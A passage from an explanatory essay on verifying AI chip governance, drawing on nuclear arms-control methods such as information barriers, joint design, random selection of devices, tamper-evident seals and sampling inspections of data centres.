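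Reber prefers software that the customer controls, which protects honest customers well, but a customer with something to hide can decline to install it or turn it off. Nvidia has partly solved this by making the tool compulsory for one group of buyers, but smugglers are not in that group. A smuggled chip that sends no report looks the same as the millions of older chips that have never sent one. Missing reports would be suspicious only if every chip had to report and someone kept a complete register.

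In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asks for a partnership between industry and government. A Chinese or European buyer might see that partnership as a reason for distrust, since Nvidia and Washington would control both the chips and how the chips' reports are interpreted.

### A red or green light between rivals

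Nuclear arms control offers the closest precedent for a device that two rivals must both trust. When one country agrees to dismantle its warheads, inspectors from another may want to confirm that a sealed container holds one. They could check with a radiation detector, but its full readings might also reveal the warhead's design, which the host country wants to keep secret.

Scientists solved this with an information barrier. The detector and a small computer sit inside a closed box. The computer compares the readings with agreed criteria, and the box shows the inspectors only a green light for a match or a red light for a failure. American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on one together. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the country dismantling them, and a radioactive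 cobalt source took the place of plutonium.

The light is easy to understand, so premise 3 holds, but premise 5 is a problem. The inspectors fear that the host has altered the box to show green regardless of what is in the container. The host fears that the inspectors have altered it to store or transmit the secret readings. Each side would like to be the last to examine the box in private, but only one can be. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host is unlikely to let the inspectors take it out of the building to check it.

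An AI company that lets a foreign government monitor its chips would have the same worry. It might accept a device that reported whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit, but not one that could copy the model's weights or its training methods.

#### Joint design

If engineers from both sides design the box together, neither side has to accept a finished product from the other, and they can leave out anything they don't both understand. This favours very simple equipment. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, of Princeton University, built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II. Nobody was planning these warhead inspections when the processor was designed, so its designers could hardly have hidden a back door for use in them. It also has only a few thousand transistors, few enough for experts to examine.

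A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so no inspector could check one in the same way. Joint design is more realistic for a small separate device, such as a guarantee processor or a meter on the network cable, than for the AI chip itself.

#### Random selection

Joint design doesn't stop the host from altering a box later. To discourage this, the two sides can build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose among them. If they build ten, the inspectors can pick one at random for the measurement and five others, none of which has been near a warhead, to take home and dismantle.

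If the host has altered all ten boxes, the inspectors will discover it when they open the first one. If the host has altered only one, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50 percent chance that they will take it home and find the alteration. If the host alters two, the chance that the inspectors use an altered box and dismantle only unaltered ones falls from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

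This assumes that the inspectors can recognise an alteration, and that the host can't touch the chosen box between selection and measurement. The inspectors therefore need a way to tell whether somebody has opened it.

#### Seals

Tamper-evident seals are the usual way to show an absent overseer whether a device has been opened, but they have a poor record. In 1997, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported that they had learned to defeat all 94 types of seal they studied, including some used to protect critical materials, with quick and inexpensive methods. Anyone with private access to one of these seals and some practice could have opened it without leaving evidence.

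Seals still have some value. Johnston and Garcia had time to study each type, and they thought better training for inspectors would help, since a seal depends on someone knowing what to look for. Johnston later proposed seals that hold a secret number and erase it when opened. An intruder might repair the fastening perfectly but couldn't restore a number they had never seen. The secure enclosure for AI chips relies on the same idea.

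#### Inspection

Unlike the regulator in her office, an inspector in the data centre can connect his own computer directly to a randomly chosen server, so the operator can't pass the challenge to another machine. He can also open the server to look for anything that shouldn't be there, and count the machines to compare their number with the building's electricity use.

An inspector can also choose which servers to open at random. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers and the company has altered 100 of them. If the inspector opens 300, he has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the altered servers. If the company has altered only one, his chance falls to 3 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch the large-scale cheating needed to train a big model in secret, but it would probably miss the theft of a single key.

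Inspectors can't check a building they don't know about, and software can change an hour after they leave. AI companies own enormous numbers of chips and change their software constantly, whereas warheads are few and stay much the same for years. Inspectors could visit only occasionally, so the regulator would still rely on attestation reports between visits. She could use the inspectors' findings to judge how far to trust those reports, provided the company couldn't predict which servers they would open.
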